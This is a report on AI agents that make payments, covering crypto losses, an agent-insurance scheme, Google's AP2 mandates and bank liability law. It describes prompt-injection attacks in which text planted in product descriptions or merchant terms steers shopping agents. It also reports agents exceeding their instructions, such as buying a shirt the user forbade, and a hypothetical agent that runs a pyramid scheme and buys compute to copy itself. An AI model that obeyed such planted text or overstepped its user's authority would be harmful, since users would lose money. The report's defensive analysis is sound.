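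Delays have a similar weakness, because they only help if somebody is watching, and nobody at xAI was watching Grok's wallet. An expiring key might have worked better there, since the wallet would have closed by default when no one renewed it. Expiry would not have helped Lobstar Wilde, whose permission was still current when it made its mistake. It might not have helped at Binance either, because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can often collect new credentials as the old ones expire.

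### What is different about crypto

All of these losses were in cryptocurrency, where recovery depends heavily on which asset the thief holds. The position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025, since updated) argues that agents with crypto can cause harms that agents with bank accounts can't. Crypto payments are irreversible, they don't need a bank that could refuse them, and the addresses don't carry names. An agent can also deploy a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by itself.

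Marino and Juels give the example of an agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings however it likes, and which launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the authorities find the scheme, they may be unable to shut it down, and if the agent itself runs on a decentralised network, there may be no obvious person to arrest. Marino and Juels want researchers to test agents for such abilities before release and to develop kill switches for the contracts that agents deploy. A kill switch has to be part of the contract from the start, since its creator usually can't change the code later. They would also count the ability to use crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, partly because an agent could use it to buy computing power and copy itself.

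The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and people have run plenty of schemes like it without AI. Agents mainly add speed and scale, along with the possibility that no human intended the fraud. Marino and Juels say that blockchain accounts generally cannot be frozen, but in the Binance case companies and governments froze more than two-fifths of the stolen value within weeks. The $27.8 million that Binance got back was in USD1, a stablecoin issued by the company BitGo. USD1's smart contract lets its managers move frozen tokens without the holder's consent, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). Bitcoin has no issuer with that power, so recovering it usually means getting the thief's key or intercepting the coins at an exchange.

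Binance also had help from the FBI, which seized assets, and from a court in Abu Dhabi, which granted a freezing order. Most owners of an agent would not get such help. An owner who loses $150,000 may have to hope, as Bankr did, that whoever took the money returns most of it.

### Insuring a promise

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a way to pay victims without a lawsuit or a long argument about what the agent was thinking. The company that provides an agent promises that it will keep to certain rules, and puts money behind the promise. A rule for payments might say that the agent pays only suppliers on a list L and never more than a cap c:

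promise broken if, for any recorded payment, recipient ∉ L or amount > c

The scheme then works like this:

1. The provider deposits a reserve in a smart contract. The contract stores the payout and digital fingerprints of the rule and its settings, so the provider cannot quietly change them.
2. Software between the model and its tools records each action, including the payment's recipient, amount and result. After each record it sends the user a signed fingerprint of everything recorded so far.
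3. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and pays a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The provider has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks it against the fingerprints, which would reveal any later alteration, and applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the rule, or the provider can't produce a matching record, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

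If the cap is $500 and the agent pays $600, the provider has broken its promise, whether a stranger deceived the agent, the agent misplaced a decimal point, or it ignored the limit. The same record always leads to the same verdict, so nobody has to establish intent, which is what makes manipulation law hard to apply to AI agents. But this also limits what a provider can promise. It can promise that the agent will never pay a supplier outside the list, but not that the agent will never make a foolish purchase, because someone would have to interpret "foolish".

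A promise can also require the user's permission. The verifier then checks that the user approved that exact action, with the same recipient and amount, before the payment. A merchant might check a signed mandate under Google's Agent Payments Protocol in much the same way.

Hua and colleagues tested the method on three collections of agent tasks, most of which were not about payments. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many misses happened because the user's permission or another relevant fact appeared only in conversation. When the researchers changed the software to record such facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%. Payment rules should be among the easier rules to check, since a payment request normally states a recipient and an amount.

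The false alarm rate rose from 6.7% before the change to 7.4% after it, which is high when each false alarm could cost money. If the later rate held across 10,000 sessions in which the agent behaved properly, a provider could face about 740 valid-looking claims for promises it had kept. It would have to include that cost in its prices or limit itself to its most clear-cut rules.

The scheme would have worked better for some of the 2026 losses than for others. A promise to cap payments would easily have covered Lobstar Wilde's gift, but Pash both ran the agent and owned the wallet, so he would have been insuring himself. Bankr could have promised that its bot would pay only approved addresses, but the registered user would have had to make the claim, and nobody at xAI was looking after the wallet. The scheme would not have covered the Binance theft, because the thieves submitted withdrawals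 through a compromised service, and Hua and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with or bypassed the record-keeping software.

The size of the payout is also a problem. Hua and colleagues criticise the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which generally cap liability at twelve months of fees, because the compensation may not match the loss. Their own payout has the same defect because it is fixed in advance. In their example, it is 0.1 ETH per claim from a reserve of 1 ETH, enough for ten claims. A larger payout would give users more reason to trick the agent into breaking its promise, since they can collect when it does. Hua and colleagues accept that users can collect this way, on the grounds that an agent should keep to its rules even when its user tries to trick it. But no current model is reliably immune to prompt injection, so if a provider promised to cover a $150,000 loss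 in full, anyone able to cause such a loss could collect $150,000.

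## Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A spending policy can stop an agent from paying too much, but the shop that receives the order cannot see the policy. The shop needs another way to tell whether the customer wanted the purchase. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user approves a signed mandate, and the shop and payment companies each compare the purchase with it before doing their part. Version 0.2, released on 28 April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

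AP2 adds proof of authorisation to other protocols that handle catalogues and carts, and it works with cards or cryptocurrency. It does not move money or run a shop itself. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in a purchase as a potential attacker. Most of the design follows from that assumption.

### Five roles

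AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sets the price, signs the finished cart and supplies the goods.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token (a stand-in for the card number) for a particular purchase.
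- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate, perhaps in a banking app.

AP2 is designed for a shopping agent that uses a language model, and it allows the merchant and the payment companies to use one too. The trusted surface must be ordinary software, because a model that could alter what the user sees could get the user to approve anything. Checks on mandates must also run in ordinary software, even at a company that otherwise uses a model.

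One company can play several or all of the five roles. An agent's developer might also run the approval screen and store the cards. This is convenient, but it makes the checks less independent, and one break-in could defeat several of them.

### Two mandates and one signed cart

The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the processor and any card network what the agent may pay. Keeping them separate protects the user's privacy, since the payment companies do not need to know what the user bought.

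Each mandate has two forms. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has not yet chosen. Every purchase ends with closed mandates, but a user who is absent signs only the open ones.

A hash ties the two closed mandates together. This is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. The merchant signs the finished cart, and the fingerprint is normally:

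h = SHA-256(signed cart)

Both closed mandates contain h, the cart's fingerprint. If a thief tries to use a stolen payment mandate for another cart, the fingerprints will differ and the processor should refuse the payment.

The payment companies have h but not the cart, so a company could try to learn what the user bought by hashing every likely cart until the result matched h. AP2 prevents this by requiring randomness in the merchant's signature or in the cart itself, which makes h impossible to guess from the shop's catalogue.

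### Buying shoes with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes and chooses a pair that costs $110.

1. The agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent selects one of the user's cards, drafts the two closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
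4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a token. It refuses if the signature is invalid or someone has altered the mandate.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed, and refuses if they do not match.
6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and charges $110.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

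The signature in the third step can be made with a key that a bank or another trusted issuer has linked to the user. Alternatively, the agent's developer can sign with its own key once the user has approved. This is simpler, but everyone else then has to trust the developer that the user saw and approved the mandate. AP2 requires the developer to prevent the agent from accessing this key.

According to the specification, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this process when the user is present to approve the cart. AP2 is more useful when the user is absent.

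### Buying shoes with the user absent

Now suppose the same user wants the agent to wait for a sale and gives it the instruction "running shoes, at most $120, one purchase". The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and the user approves them on the trusted surface.

AP2 has a condition that lists acceptable products by identification number, but no standard condition for a category such as running shoes, so the agent has to turn the user's words into a list. Suppose the agent lists three models in the user's size, all from one shop.

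| Instruction | Condition in the open mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | One item from a list of three products | Merchant |
| From this shop | The shop's name and identifier | Merchant and credential provider |
| At most $120 | A maximum of 12,000 cents | Credential provider |
| One purchase | A quantity of one, with no permission for repeat payments | Merchant checks the quantity |

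The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. They should also have an expiry date. The user then leaves, and two weeks later one of the three pairs falls to $115.

1. The agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key.
3. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks both signatures, the shop and the price, and releases a token.
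4. The merchant checks the open and closed checkout mandates, and compares the shoes with the list.
5. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and charges $115.

The next table shows what happens if the agent makes a mistake or follows planted instructions.

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Buys a pair for $135 | The credential provider refuses |
| Buys running shoes that are not on the list | The merchant refuses |
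| Puts two pairs in the cart | The merchant refuses |
| Pays a different shop | The credential provider refuses, even if the shop does not |
| Uses an approval for a cart that has since changed | The merchant refuses, because the fingerprints differ |
| Gives the open mandates to another agent | The merchant and credential provider refuse that agent's signature |
| Buys a second pair in a separate purchase | The agent's own software must prevent it, and the payment companies may refuse |
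| Buys the worst of the three pairs for $119 | Everyone accepts |

A company that does not recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. It can then send the purchase back for the user to approve in person, which is safe but defeats the purpose of delegating it.

The price limit is easy to get wrong because the documentation is inconsistent about its units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example below the definition uses 100.50. If one company wrote 12,000 to mean cents and another read it as dollars, the user's limit would rise from $120 to $12,000. Lobstar Wilde's costly gift also involved a decimal error, so the handling of units is worth testing before anyone uses the protocol with real money.

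### Protection against reuse

Version 0.1 mainly covered purchases that the user approved on the spot. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that someone could reuse a version 0.1 mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without detection.

Version 0.2 makes this harder. Each closed mandate that an agent signs contains a fingerprint of the open mandate it is based on, so nobody can attach it to a more permissive one. Only the agent named in the open mandate can sign the closed one. After presenting a mandate, the agent must not try another purchase under it unless a signed receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed.

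That last rule is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. The documentation addresses this by putting ordinary software between the model and the agent's key, and by preventing the model from altering receipts. The payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. If they do not and the agent's software fails, the agent could buy pair after pair at $115, each within the $120 limit. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of used mandates.

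Giving a mandate a short lifetime also limits its reuse. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation expire after an hour. Someone waiting for a sale needs a mandate that lasts much longer, though, and the agent's key has to stay safe throughout.

### What a valid signature proves

The attempt in the last row of the table is the hardest problem for AP2. Suppose the three pairs of shoes on the list cost $89, $95 and $119, and the $119 pair is the worst. Its seller plants text in the product description that persuades the agent to choose that pair. The shoes are on the list, the price is under $120, and nobody has altered the cart. The signatures prove that the user approved the conditions and that the agent chose these shoes, but not that the choice reflected what the user wanted.

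The planted text can also take effect earlier, when the agent draws up the list. The user might notice a poor list on the approval screen, but people who delegate their shopping to avoid comparing shoes probably won't compare them at that stage.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this kind of manipulation on version 0.1. They built a shopping system from four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the system recommended suitable shoes. When one description contained planted instructions, the system ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences.

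Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and the test used only one request and one model. It also measured recommendations, not purchases. The user still had to approve the cart, so an attentive user could have declined. Under version 0.2, an agent with a broad open mandate could complete the purchase without that approval.

Debi and colleagues also played a dishonest user who tried to get other customers' data from the system. They succeeded in two of ten trials, and in three more the system partly attempted to fetch the data. This has less to do with AP2 than with the system's design, which let a language model control whose records were released. An ordinary access check would have prevented it. They recommend such a check outside the model, along with filters for planted text, but tested neither.

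AP2's designers expect manipulated choices and rely on the conditions to limit the damage. In the shoe example, the user can lose at most $120 on one purchase. This is an improvement on giving an agent free access to a wallet, but it works only if the conditions match what the user wanted, and an attacker can try to influence the conditions too.

### How a user can sign the wrong limit

Aviv and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, demonstrated this on a test system running version 0.2. A user asked for one camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms stated that such a purchase might need authority for up to $80, and the agent drafted an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no named shop. A second agent was supposed to catch such differences, but an update had loosened its instructions. The user accepted the explanation and approved the mandate, and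 the merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

Every check worked, because the companies enforced the limit the user had signed. Aviv and colleagues propose three remedies. A fixed rule outside the model should decide when a change needs the user's attention. Text from a merchant should be able to supply a price but never raise a limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, flag a mandate that names no shop, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit.

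The screen can enforce that limit only if it has the correct figure. In AP2 the agent drafts what the screen displays, so a manipulated agent could supply the wrong figure for both the limit and the display. Users would be safer typing "$120" into the trusted surface themselves, which would also make them more likely to notice a different number.

### Forty-eight threats

The camera purchase is one of five demonstrations in a study by Aviv and colleagues, who divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and considered five ways of deploying AP2. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. The others add separate tools for each side, teams of agents, a marketplace that hides the actual sellers, or a tool server that both sides share.

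They found 48 threats:

| What the attacker corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 |
| The authority behind a signature | 9 |
| Software, or the way agents find each other | 13 |
| The state of a transaction, for example by reusing a mandate | 9 |
| Records of who was responsible | 7 |

They scored each threat from 0 to 10:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2

C is the threat's severity on a standard scale for software flaws. A measures how far the threat involves features of agents, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. The factor of 0.97 lowers the score slightly because the attacks have been demonstrated but have not appeared in real use. Planting text before a mandate is signed has a C of 8.3 and an A of 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. Scores of 7.0 or more count as high, and eight threats reach that level in at least one type of deployment.

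The formula gives more weight to threats specific to agents. Even a flaw with the maximum C of 10 needs an A of at least 4.5 to rate as high. Theft of a signing key could be disastrous but is not among the eight, so the list is not a complete set of priorities for a company. Eight independent experts scored a sample of 25 threats and chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the method consistently, but not that the scores predict actual losses.

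The five demonstrations cover all eight high threats. The table describes the other four.

| What goes wrong | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|
| A competitor's tool has nearly the same name as the real one. It collects transaction details and uses them to call the credential provider | Tie each tool name to one server, and make every call carry a signature that identifies the caller and its role |
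| A credential provider that serves many shops gives one shop a token belonging to another shop's customer | Label each record with the shop it belongs to, and check the label before releasing anything |
| A false directory entry makes the agent fall back to version 0.1 | Accept only the exact protocol identifier, and otherwise stop |
| A fraudster's own agent reports that a payment with a stolen card is low-risk | Accept risk information only with a signature from an authorised source |

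The stolen-card attack exploits a mismatch between AP2's documentation and its code. The documentation says the trusted surface collects the risk signals, but in Google's reference implementation the shopping agent fills them in. Changing the code to match the documentation should be fairly simple.

Aviv and colleagues used their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2, and Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. The demonstrations therefore show what can happen if a company builds a system with these weaknesses. They do not show how many companies will build one, and the study's evaluation does not measure how often the attacks succeed or how well the mitigations work.

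It does test a scanner that looks for the threats in a company's software. The scanner reads the code, compares the rules that different roles apply, and runs test attacks. With all three methods on, it found 14 of 18 weaknesses in the test system. It missed planted text in the deployment with teams of agents but found the same weakness in two other deployments. Its false alarm rate in real use is unknown.

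### Other ways to authorise an agent's payment

Several other schemes let agents pay, and they prove different things.

| Scheme | How it works | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs a purchase or the conditions for one | What the user approved |
| x402, started by Coinbase | A web server asks for payment, and the agent pays and repeats its request | That the agent paid for this request |
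| Machine Payments Protocol, by Stripe and Tempo | The server issues a payment challenge, the agent answers it, and the server returns a receipt | That the payment belongs to this exact request, if the server uses that option |
| ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard | A public registry, by Gong's account | Which agent this is, and its reputation |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A tamper-evident record of what the user authorised, designed to work with AP2 | What the user approved |
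| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web requests | That the merchant is dealing with a recognised agent |

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol suit small, frequent purchases such as data or computing time, where asking the user each time would be absurd. The Machine Payments Protocol can also open a session in which the agent sets money aside and spends it gradually. In both, the owner's protection comes mainly from the limits on the agent's wallet. A company could combine them with AP2, whose developers have published a sample purchase that pays through x402.

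Mao and colleagues compared these protocols, except the two card networks' schemes, with several others and found that none covered all five security dimensions in their survey. Agent integrity was outside the scope of most of the protocols, which is consistent with the experiments on AP2. Not every gap is a defect, since a payment protocol can hardly be expected to prevent spoofing on a stock exchange. Parts of their account of AP2 are doubtful. For example, they credit it with support for escrow, which is not among the features of version 0.2. The general finding does not depend on these details.

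### Who uses AP2?

AP2 has influential supporters but little visible use. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The group's payments committee, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing a standard from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). That standard may therefore differ from AP2 version 0.2.

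The Universal Commerce Protocol, which lets agents browse shops and fill carts, offers AP2 mandates as an optional extension. In the protocol's 25 August 2026 version, the extension is active only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it. Google's published samples use mock payment companies, so developers can try AP2 without moving real money.

The card networks are making their own arrangements. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in September Mastercard and the blockchain company Alchemy introduced a way for agents to pay. Mastercard has since formed a partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

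PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. If the prediction is right, many merchants will support several protocols and versions at once. They will then need firm rules about when an agent may switch to a weaker one, because an attacker who can force the switch does not have to defeat the stronger one.

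## AI agents in bank accounts, and who bears the loss

A signed mandate is useful only where shops and payment companies accept it. A customer can instead give an agent their bank password, but the bank then has no information about what the agent may do. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that large American banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Bonk (2026) relayed the story the same day in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Engadget).

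### Agents behind a customer's password

In most of these cases the customer had agreed to the access and supplied the login, but the bank's rules required customers to log in themselves. Some agents also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence that agents acted independently is thin. Mills relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how much money was lost, and Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Many banks also cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so they can hardly know that it departed from the customer's instructions.

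An agent that runs in the customer's own browser can look to the bank like the customer, because it uses the same device, internet connection and password. An agent that runs in a data centre can look like a thief's software, because it logs in from an unfamiliar machine and works faster than any person could. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports the view of two industry leaders that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer.

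The banks mostly responded by shutting agents out, and Morgan Stanley began blocking them. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. JPMorgan is keeping agents out while it builds its own protective tools.

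In November several banks also changed their terms. Citi's new agreement treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, according to the same report. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

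Banks have a commercial reason to be strict. An agent could move idle cash from a current account, where the average American rate is 0.1%, into an account paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security concerns can still be genuine, but a ban on agents protects those deposits as well as the customers. Regulators privately welcomed the access restrictions in October. They are now examining whether banks are treating customers unfairly over liability, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

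### Six banks on shopping agents

A month before the Axios story, Bank of America had joined NatWest, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB in a report on AI agents that shop. The banks said customers were enthusiastic but the technology was moving faster than standards and consumer protection. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote, as quoted in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

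Two of the risks they describe have little to do with hacking. An agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or it may steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. The second could cost the customer a lot without any visible error, because the right to a refund depends heavily on how the money left the account.

The banks want sellers and payment companies to know when an agent is involved, and want more openness about how agents decide. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies are already going ahead without the banks,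 so the banks may not get to set the rules.

### What the law calls an authorised payment

Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login and asks it to pay household bills of up to $200 each. The agent might exceed its instructions and spend $600 on a holiday. A fraudster might trick it with a bill that contains hidden text with new bank details. Or a thief might steal the login from the agent's provider and empty the account.

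In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given a card, login or other means of access. Under the regulation's official commentary, if that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

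The commentary refers to relatives and co-workers, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court might treat the agent as the customer's own tool, or treat its provider as the person who received the login. The customer would probably have to pay for the holiday either way.

Beliūnas (2026) says in the newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that, under Regulation E, customers who share a password take on the liability. That seems right for payments the agent makes itself. It is much less convincing when a thief steals the login, because the customer never gave it to the thief. The thief's transfers are unauthorised, and the customer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under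 it, so a bank probably can't use its terms to make the customer pay for a stolen login. The case is harder if a hacker takes control of the agent and has it send the money, because the customer did give that agent access.

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is authorised if the person using the card had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder made it look to others as if that person had permission. In 1978 an Alabama appeals court held a man liable for about $5,300 that an associate had charged to his card, although he had told the associate to spend no more than $500. An AI agent with a saved card number is in a similar position to the associate. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that never arrived.

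The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, sees possible gaps in how both Acts apply to agents' payments, but its *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* does not call for immediate new rules. Lawyers expect the gaps to lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. Banks must normally also apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. A customer who approves the $600 holiday on their phone has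 authorised it. If the agent completed the payment without involving the customer, because an exemption applied or the agent could read the codes, the customer can argue that they never consented. The bank's record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent.

A European customer loses at most €50 when a thief uses their stolen login, unless the customer was grossly negligent. Whether giving a password to an AI company counts as gross negligence is an open question. PSD2 gives customers no general right to a refund if a fraudster tricks them into authorising a payment.

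In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would change some of this. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments made in 2026. Banks would refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and would treat a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters as unauthorised. A customer whose agent obeyed a doctored bill could argue that the fraudster had altered the payment, but the negotiators do not seem to have had agents in mind.

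Britain kept the EU's rule on consent and limits the customer's share of a loss from a stolen login to £35, again unless the customer was grossly negligent. Since October 2024 it has also made banks reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. Sakharova's *The PSR's new fraud refund rules* gives the maximum refund as £85,000 and the deadline for paying it as five days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

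The table applies these rules to the customer with the $200 limit. Courts have rarely had to apply the rules to AI agents, so even entries not marked "unsettled" are predictions.

| Event | US bank transfer | US credit card | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Customer pays | Customer pays, unless they can reject the goods | Unsettled: did the customer consent? | Unsettled: did the customer consent? |
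| Fraudster deceives the agent | Unsettled; probably the customer | Card issuer or merchant's side, if the goods never arrive; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled; probably the customer | Unsettled: does the refund scheme cover deceived software? |
| Thief steals the login | Bank pays all but $50, after a prompt report | Card issuer pays all but $50 | Bank pays all but €50; unsettled if sharing the login was grossly negligent | Bank pays all but £35; unsettled if sharing the login was grossly negligent |

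### When the fraudster deceives only the software

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, by Arzu Abbasova, examines the case of a deceived agent in Britain. RUSI, a British security think tank, published the article on 2 December 2026. Abbasova imagines a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the agent pays it without the owner personally approving the payment.

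The business can seek a refund in two ways, but Abbasova concludes that both may fail. It can argue that the payment was unauthorised, but British law lets a payer consent in advance, and the owner knowingly gave the agent authority to settle invoices. It can also claim under the reimbursement scheme, which covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. But that scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived a program.

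The same fraud might qualify for a refund if the agent had only given advice. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT's answers to shopping queries included links to copies of shoe brand Russell & Bromley's closed website. A British customer who followed such a link and paid by bank transfer would have a good claim under the scheme, because a person was deceived. There seems little reason for the customer to lose that claim because they let the agent make the payment.

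A court could avoid that result by treating the agent as the owner's tool. The fraudster sent the invoice to the business to get the business's money, and a letter that fools a clerk also fools the employer. But this reading stretches the scheme's wording, and a bank facing thousands of such claims would contest it. A more reliable solution would be a short amendment saying that deceiving software that acts for a customer counts as deceiving the customer.

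The consent argument depends on how much authority the owner gave the agent. As Abbasova notes, permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. If the owner gave only the narrower permission, the payment to the fraudster fell outside it, and the owner has a much stronger claim that the payment was unauthorised. The owner would still have to prove what they had permitted.

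### Good records and an unanswered question

AP2's mandates would help with that proof because they record the conditions a user approved, but they do not determine who pays. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

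When an agent buys something against the user's instructions, the cause is often a standing permission. The user may have let the agent use their shopping account weeks earlier, and the access token still works at the checkout. The shop doesn't see today's instruction not to buy, because only the agent's provider receives it. Banks, too, may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to a November conference discussion reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

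Luitel proposes in Fortune that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies' software can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the limits, the provider would sign them, and each company would check them before acting. A shop that required an AP2 mandate would already refuse the shirt order, because the user never signed one. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify such delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

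Even a perfect chain of records would leave some disputes open. Mastercard recounts a viral video in which someone manipulates an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. If the user had approved groceries up to $500, every record would be in order, and the seller might not have lied. The records would show exactly what happened, but not whether the user is legally bound by the agent's foolish bargain.

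### Who should pay?

Economists who study accident law often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent payment in 10,000 goes wrong and loses $500, an average of 5 cents a payment. A check that costs the bank 2 cents a payment would prevent these losses. A bank that bears the losses will pay for the check. If customers bear the losses, the bank saves 2 cents a payment by skipping the check, and customers lose an average of 5 cents a payment.

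The new bank terms place the loss on the user. This gives users a reason to choose their agent carefully, set low limits and avoid giving out passwords. But a user can't inspect a language model or protect it from planted text, and the bank has less reason to look for fraud.

Britain's refund scheme places scam losses on banks, which can see patterns across millions of accounts. Extending it to deceived agents would encourage banks to monitor payments more closely, and receiving banks to close fraudsters' accounts. But a bank that must pay for every agent's mistake may ban agents, particularly if the ban also protects its cheap deposits. Some customers might also take less care.

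Merchants may bear the loss by default. IXOPAY, a payments company that sells a product for this problem, says card issuers will not share the risk until they can verify who authorised a purchase, which leaves it with merchants. A merchant that bears the risk has a good reason to demand a mandate and compare it with the cart, but it cannot guard against an instruction it never receives. Small shops may turn agents away. A fraudulent shop will have vanished by the time anyone complains, so its payment processor bears the loss and has a reason to vet shops more carefully.

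The agent's provider has the most control over whether the agent misreads a request or obeys planted text. Making the provider pay for the resulting losses would encourage it to enforce limits in ordinary software outside the model. The agent insurance proposed by Hua and colleagues is a voluntary form of provider liability. Provider liability works badly when the provider is a small company that cannot afford the claims, and it does not work at all for an open-source agent that the customer runs at home.

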